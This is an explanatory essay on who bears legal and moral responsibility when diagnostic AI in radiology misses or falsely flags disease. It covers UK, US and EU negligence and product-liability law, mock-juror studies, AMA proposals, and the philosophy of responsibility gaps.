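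In English law, a patient can lose a claim against a clearly careless doctor if he cannot show that the carelessness probably caused the harm. If his chance of a cure fell from 70% at the time of the scan to 30% by the time of the diagnosis, he can show that the delay probably prevented his cure. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis of lymphoma reduced the patient's chance from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance because he would probably not have been cured anyway. Many American states and France allow patients to claim for the lost chance.

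Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence. In the United Kingdom, a patient treated by the National Health Service (NHS) normally sues the hospital trust, not the doctor. In the United States, many radiologists are independent contractors, so a hospital can sometimes avoid paying for their mistakes. A patient could also sue a hospital for its own failings, such as allowing only a few seconds to read each scan or ignoring signs that the software was failing on one scanner.

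### Product liability and the new EU directive

Under strict product liability, a maker must pay if a defect in its product causes harm, however careful the maker was.

If the radiologist dismissed a correct flag from the AI, the tool has no obvious defect. The patient could argue that constant false alarms had led radiologists to ignore it, but the maker would reply that it had disclosed the tool's specificity. If the AI and the radiologist both missed the cancer, that one miss does not prove a defect, because even a tool that works as described will miss some cancers. The patient has a stronger claim if the tool misses far more than the maker stated, perhaps on images from one type of scanner. A single scan can't show this, so the patient needs data that the maker or the hospital holds.

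Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, should make such claims easier. It expressly covers software, including AI, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Companies that embed AI in medical devices or apps count as manufacturers under the new directive, according to a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026).

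Four of the directive's rules are particularly relevant to diagnostic AI:

- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the maker refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The maker can try to disprove them.
- The maker remains liable for defects that come from software updates under its control.
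- The maker owes the patient full compensation even if somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm.

If a defective tool and the radiologist both miss the same finding, the tool's maker can't avoid paying the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. It can only try to recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist afterwards.

The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes how hard it is to prove what caused a clinical error when nobody can see how an AI reached its result. The presumptions address this problem, but they are of little use if the records no longer exist. Cognizant notes that the AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. The man in the example learned of his cancer after eighteen months, by which time the hospital could have deleted the logs.

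The directive leaves negligence by doctors and hospitals to national law. A separate proposal on fault and AI would have covered more of this area, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Outside the European Union, claims against makers are less certain. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The article also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies the role of algorithms in society. He says that courts around the country now hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but this general remark doesn't settle how courts will treat medical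 tools that leave the decision to a doctor.

In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability, but its drafters had physical goods in mind, and it is doubtful whether the Act applies to stand-alone software. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the United Kingdom and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers of healthcare software liable.

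| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the doctor's care | Often a lay jury, after hearing experts from both sides | A judge, after hearing experts | A judge, in Germany usually relying on a court-appointed expert |
| Dismissed flag | Claim against the radiologist, and sometimes the hospital | Claim against the NHS trust or a private radiologist, which fails if a responsible body of radiologists would have done the same | Claim against the hospital or doctor under national law |
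| Shared miss | As above, plus a possible claim against the maker if the court treats software as a product | As above, with a doubtful product claim | As above, plus a product claim if the tool was defective, easier for tools marketed after 9 December 2026 |

### What mock jurors decide

Bettelheim reported that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit (*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Axios, 23 November 2026). The main figures come from a study that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

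Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged fictional lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table gives the published figures for the brain bleed.

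| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The share of people who sided with the patient was therefore about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was 6 points lower than with no AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since each version had at most about 270 people. In the lung cancer case, which is close to the dismissed flag, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

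The radiologist's reading was equally wrong in every version, and only the AI's result differed. Jurors seem to have treated a correct AI flag as proof that the cancer or bleed was easy to see.

Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as magic and sympathize more with the doctor once they learn that it makes mistakes. Error rates could be a strong defence when the tool has low specificity. In the screening example with a prevalence of 1%, more than 95% of flags are false alarms, and a juror who heard this would understand why a radiologist might dismiss one. The radiologist would need the figure for that hospital's patients, since the maker's test set may make the tool look much more accurate.

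Bernstein's group later used the same brain case to compare radiologists who read the image only once, with the AI's result, and those who read it twice. Reading twice made jurors less likely to see the radiologist as liable, according to Penn State, which took part in the research. But experiments in which clinicians decided before seeing the AI's answer found no clear gain in accuracy, so reading twice may protect doctors from liability more than it protects patients from errors.

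### Are juries the reason?

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined a treatment decision before the radiology studies were done. In its scenarios, an AI recommended either a standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. American adults then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

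Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so German physicians stood in for these experts.

| Average rating | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
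| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. If the usual response to a suspicious nodule is a follow-up scan, the radiologist who dismissed the flag also rejected standard advice. Physicians were more lenient overall, but they too marked down the doctor who rejected the advice, so replacing juries with experts might not remove the penalty.

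Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern held over time, but among Americans the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. People may have become less impressed by AI. However, the two studies recruited participants through different companies and excluded many of them, including almost half of the American sample in the newer study.

None of these experiments reproduces a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Their results also do not apply directly to the United Kingdom, where judges decide nearly all negligence claims. Most American claims settle before a verdict, although Tobia and colleagues point out that the expected verdict influences the settlement.

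### How liability encourages doctors to accept false alarms

A radiologist who dismisses a true alarm may face a lawsuit in which the AI's mark is evidence, whereas following up a false alarm rarely leads to court, because the patient had an unnecessary scan but turned out to be healthy. *Radiologist burnout* notes that in some hospitals the mark stays permanently on the archived image. Bernstein fears that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans mainly to protect themselves.

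The earlier rule for choosing a cut-off shows the effect. It weighs the benefit of finding a case (*B*) against the harm of a false alarm (*H*), given the chance of disease (*p*). A doctor who is afraid of a lawsuit adds a personal cost *L* to the value of catching the case:

*p* × (*B* + *L*) > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Suppose finding one case is worth 100 false alarms. Patients then benefit from follow-up when *p*, the probability that they have the disease, is above about 1%. If avoiding a lawsuit is worth another 200 false alarms to the doctor, the doctor's threshold for follow-up drops to about 0.33%.

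In the screening example, people whose flags the clinicians dismissed had about a 0.4% chance of disease, which is too low to justify follow-up for the patients' sake but high enough that a worried doctor might order it anyway. If clinicians sent all of them for a confirming test, they would find about five more cases, but the hospital would still be paying for a human check that no longer filtered out any false alarms.

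The possibility that the radiologist and the AI both miss a disease creates a weaker incentive in the opposite direction. A radiologist who finds nothing on a scan that the AI has also cleared has little legal reason to look again, even though a second search could save a life. Both incentives encourage radiologists to agree with the AI.

This is still a prediction, because these experiments measured what jurors think, not what radiologists do. The size of *L* is also invented. Doctors who work for an NHS trust probably feel less pressure than those who pay for their own insurance.

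### Who should be responsible?

Traditionally, the clinician who signs the report is responsible. This gives the patient one person to hold to account and gives the clinician a reason to look carefully. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

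The weakness of this answer is that signing a diagnosis gives the clinician little power over the software. The clinician usually doesn't choose the tool, set its cut-off or decide how long each check may take, and often can't catch its errors reliably. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that because people see the operator as in control, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". According to Bettelheim, they found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the AI's seller, the health system or regulators.

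Doctors' organisations want the law to tie responsibility more closely to control. On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. It bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Later that month, the AMA published a brief on liability that gives physicians, developers and health systems separate responsibilities. The brief also criticises indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, a hospital might have to cover the cost of claims against the company that sold it the software.

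The AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will campaign for laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice. If a defective AI product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable, not the physician. Bettelheim adds that, under this policy, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular tool should be responsible for the harm its errors cause. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' performance.

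These proposals make sense when the tool and the radiologist both missed a finding, if the tool was defective or the hospital left too little time to read the scan. They are less convincing when the radiologist dismissed the tool's flag. A complete shield for doctors who reject AI advice would protect a radiologist who dismissed the flag without looking as well as one who studied the nodule first. A narrower rule could require that jurors hear the tool's error rates and not treat the flag alone as proof of negligence.

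The AMA's position also contains a tension. It clearly separates AI, as a tool, from the practice of medicine, which it reserves for physicians. But if responsibility follows control, physicians who insist on making the final decision also keep a large share of the responsibility.

In the United Kingdom, the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, warned in June 2026 that doctors could be held liable for errors in software that others developed. Critics call a person in this position a "liability sink". The society's examples include software that misses a lung tumour on an X-ray, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. The society says current law allows courts to hold doctors fully responsible, and it wants AI to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The government replied that NHS Resolution, which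 handles negligence claims against English hospitals, was preparing guidance on liability for AI.

The society's warning applies most directly to private practice, because an NHS trust normally pays for its employees' mistakes. In NHS hospitals, liability is therefore more likely to fall on public funds than on the doctor. The regulator can still investigate the doctor, and no insurer can take the doctor's place in that investigation.

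The case for holding the maker responsible is much stronger for autonomous AI. In autonomous eye screening, the software alone makes the diagnosis. Under a 2019 AMA policy, developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure themselves against it. The clinic should still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as sending home a patient whose photograph the software had rejected.

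Most of these proposals would move costs away from the groups proposing them. Doctors' organisations want makers and hospitals to pay more. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor their own systems, and the device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, according to Bettelheim. None of these groups is neutral, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

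### Can people be responsible for what they could not check?

The argument that responsibility should follow control seems to assume that people can be responsible only for what they could have checked. Philosophers have long held that blame requires some knowledge of what one is doing and some control over it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine both, because their makers can't predict everything they will do and their users can't control it. As a result, nobody may be fairly to blame for some harm. Gitau likewise considers responsibility for AI-assisted diagnosis unresolved in both philosophy and law.

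The premise is plausible as a claim about blame. A senior doctor who receives only the word "normal", without the scan, hardly deserves blame for not seeing a nodule.

In the shared miss, however, the radiologist had the scan, the nodule was visible, and she knew how to look, so in one sense she could have seen it. But radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment found far fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used the software. If most competent people would fail in the same situation, blaming one of them seems unfair, even though success was possible. The premise therefore has to be about what a person could *reasonably be expected* to notice.

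People can also be responsible for putting themselves in a position where they can't check the AI's diagnosis. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame them for choosing to drive. A radiologist who knowingly agrees to approve scans faster than anyone can read them is responsible in a similar way, and so is the manager who sets the pace. A trainee with no power to refuse has a better excuse.

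The same reasoning narrows the gap that Matthias described. The maker couldn't have predicted that its tool would miss this man's nodule, but it knew roughly how many nodules the tool would miss. The hospital knew this too, or should have asked. Those who chose the tool and its cut-off can therefore be responsible for the rate of errors, even if nobody is to blame for a particular one. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) similarly distinguish between gaps in finding someone to blame, getting an explanation, holding public bodies to account, and making people feel obliged to prevent harm.

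Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The mock-juror results fit this pattern, since participants blamed the radiologist more when the software had worked and were not asked to judge the hospital that organised the work.

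The law can require someone to pay compensation even if they weren't at fault. Under product liability, with some exceptions, a careful maker pays for a defect it couldn't have found, and a hospital pays for an employee's mistake even if no manager could have prevented it. New Zealand compensates patients for many treatment injuries regardless of fault. A society can therefore decide who pays for AI errors without first agreeing on who is to blame.

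### Who has which duty

Some of the duties in the table are law in at least one place. The others are proposals, voluntary guidance or rules set by journals, which can reject a paper but can't award damages. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* includes California's rule in its list of state laws.

| | Law | Proposal or voluntary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pay for harm from defective products, including software marketed in the EU after 9 December 2026. Design high-risk medical devices so that people can oversee them (EU, from August 2028). | Carry adequate insurance and disclose performance (AMA, 2026). Accept liability for the results of autonomous AI (AMA, 2019). |
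| Hospital | Answer for employees' negligence and for its own. Ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement (California). Assign competent overseers and keep logs for six months (EU, from August 2028 for medical devices). | Answer for harm caused by errors of AI that it requires doctors to use (AMA). Test whether clinicians catch planted errors. |
| Clinician | Take reasonable care. Review the records that diagnostic AI creates (Texas). | Confirm and document each AI recommendation before it enters the medical record (Gitau). |
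| Teacher | Take reasonable care when supervising trainees who treat patients. | Verify teaching cases and ask trainees how they used AI. |
| Investigator | Obtain the consent and ethical approval that national law requires, and protect participants' data. | Take responsibility for everything in a paper, including what AI produced (journal rules). Plan in advance how to respond when a tool flags a participant. |
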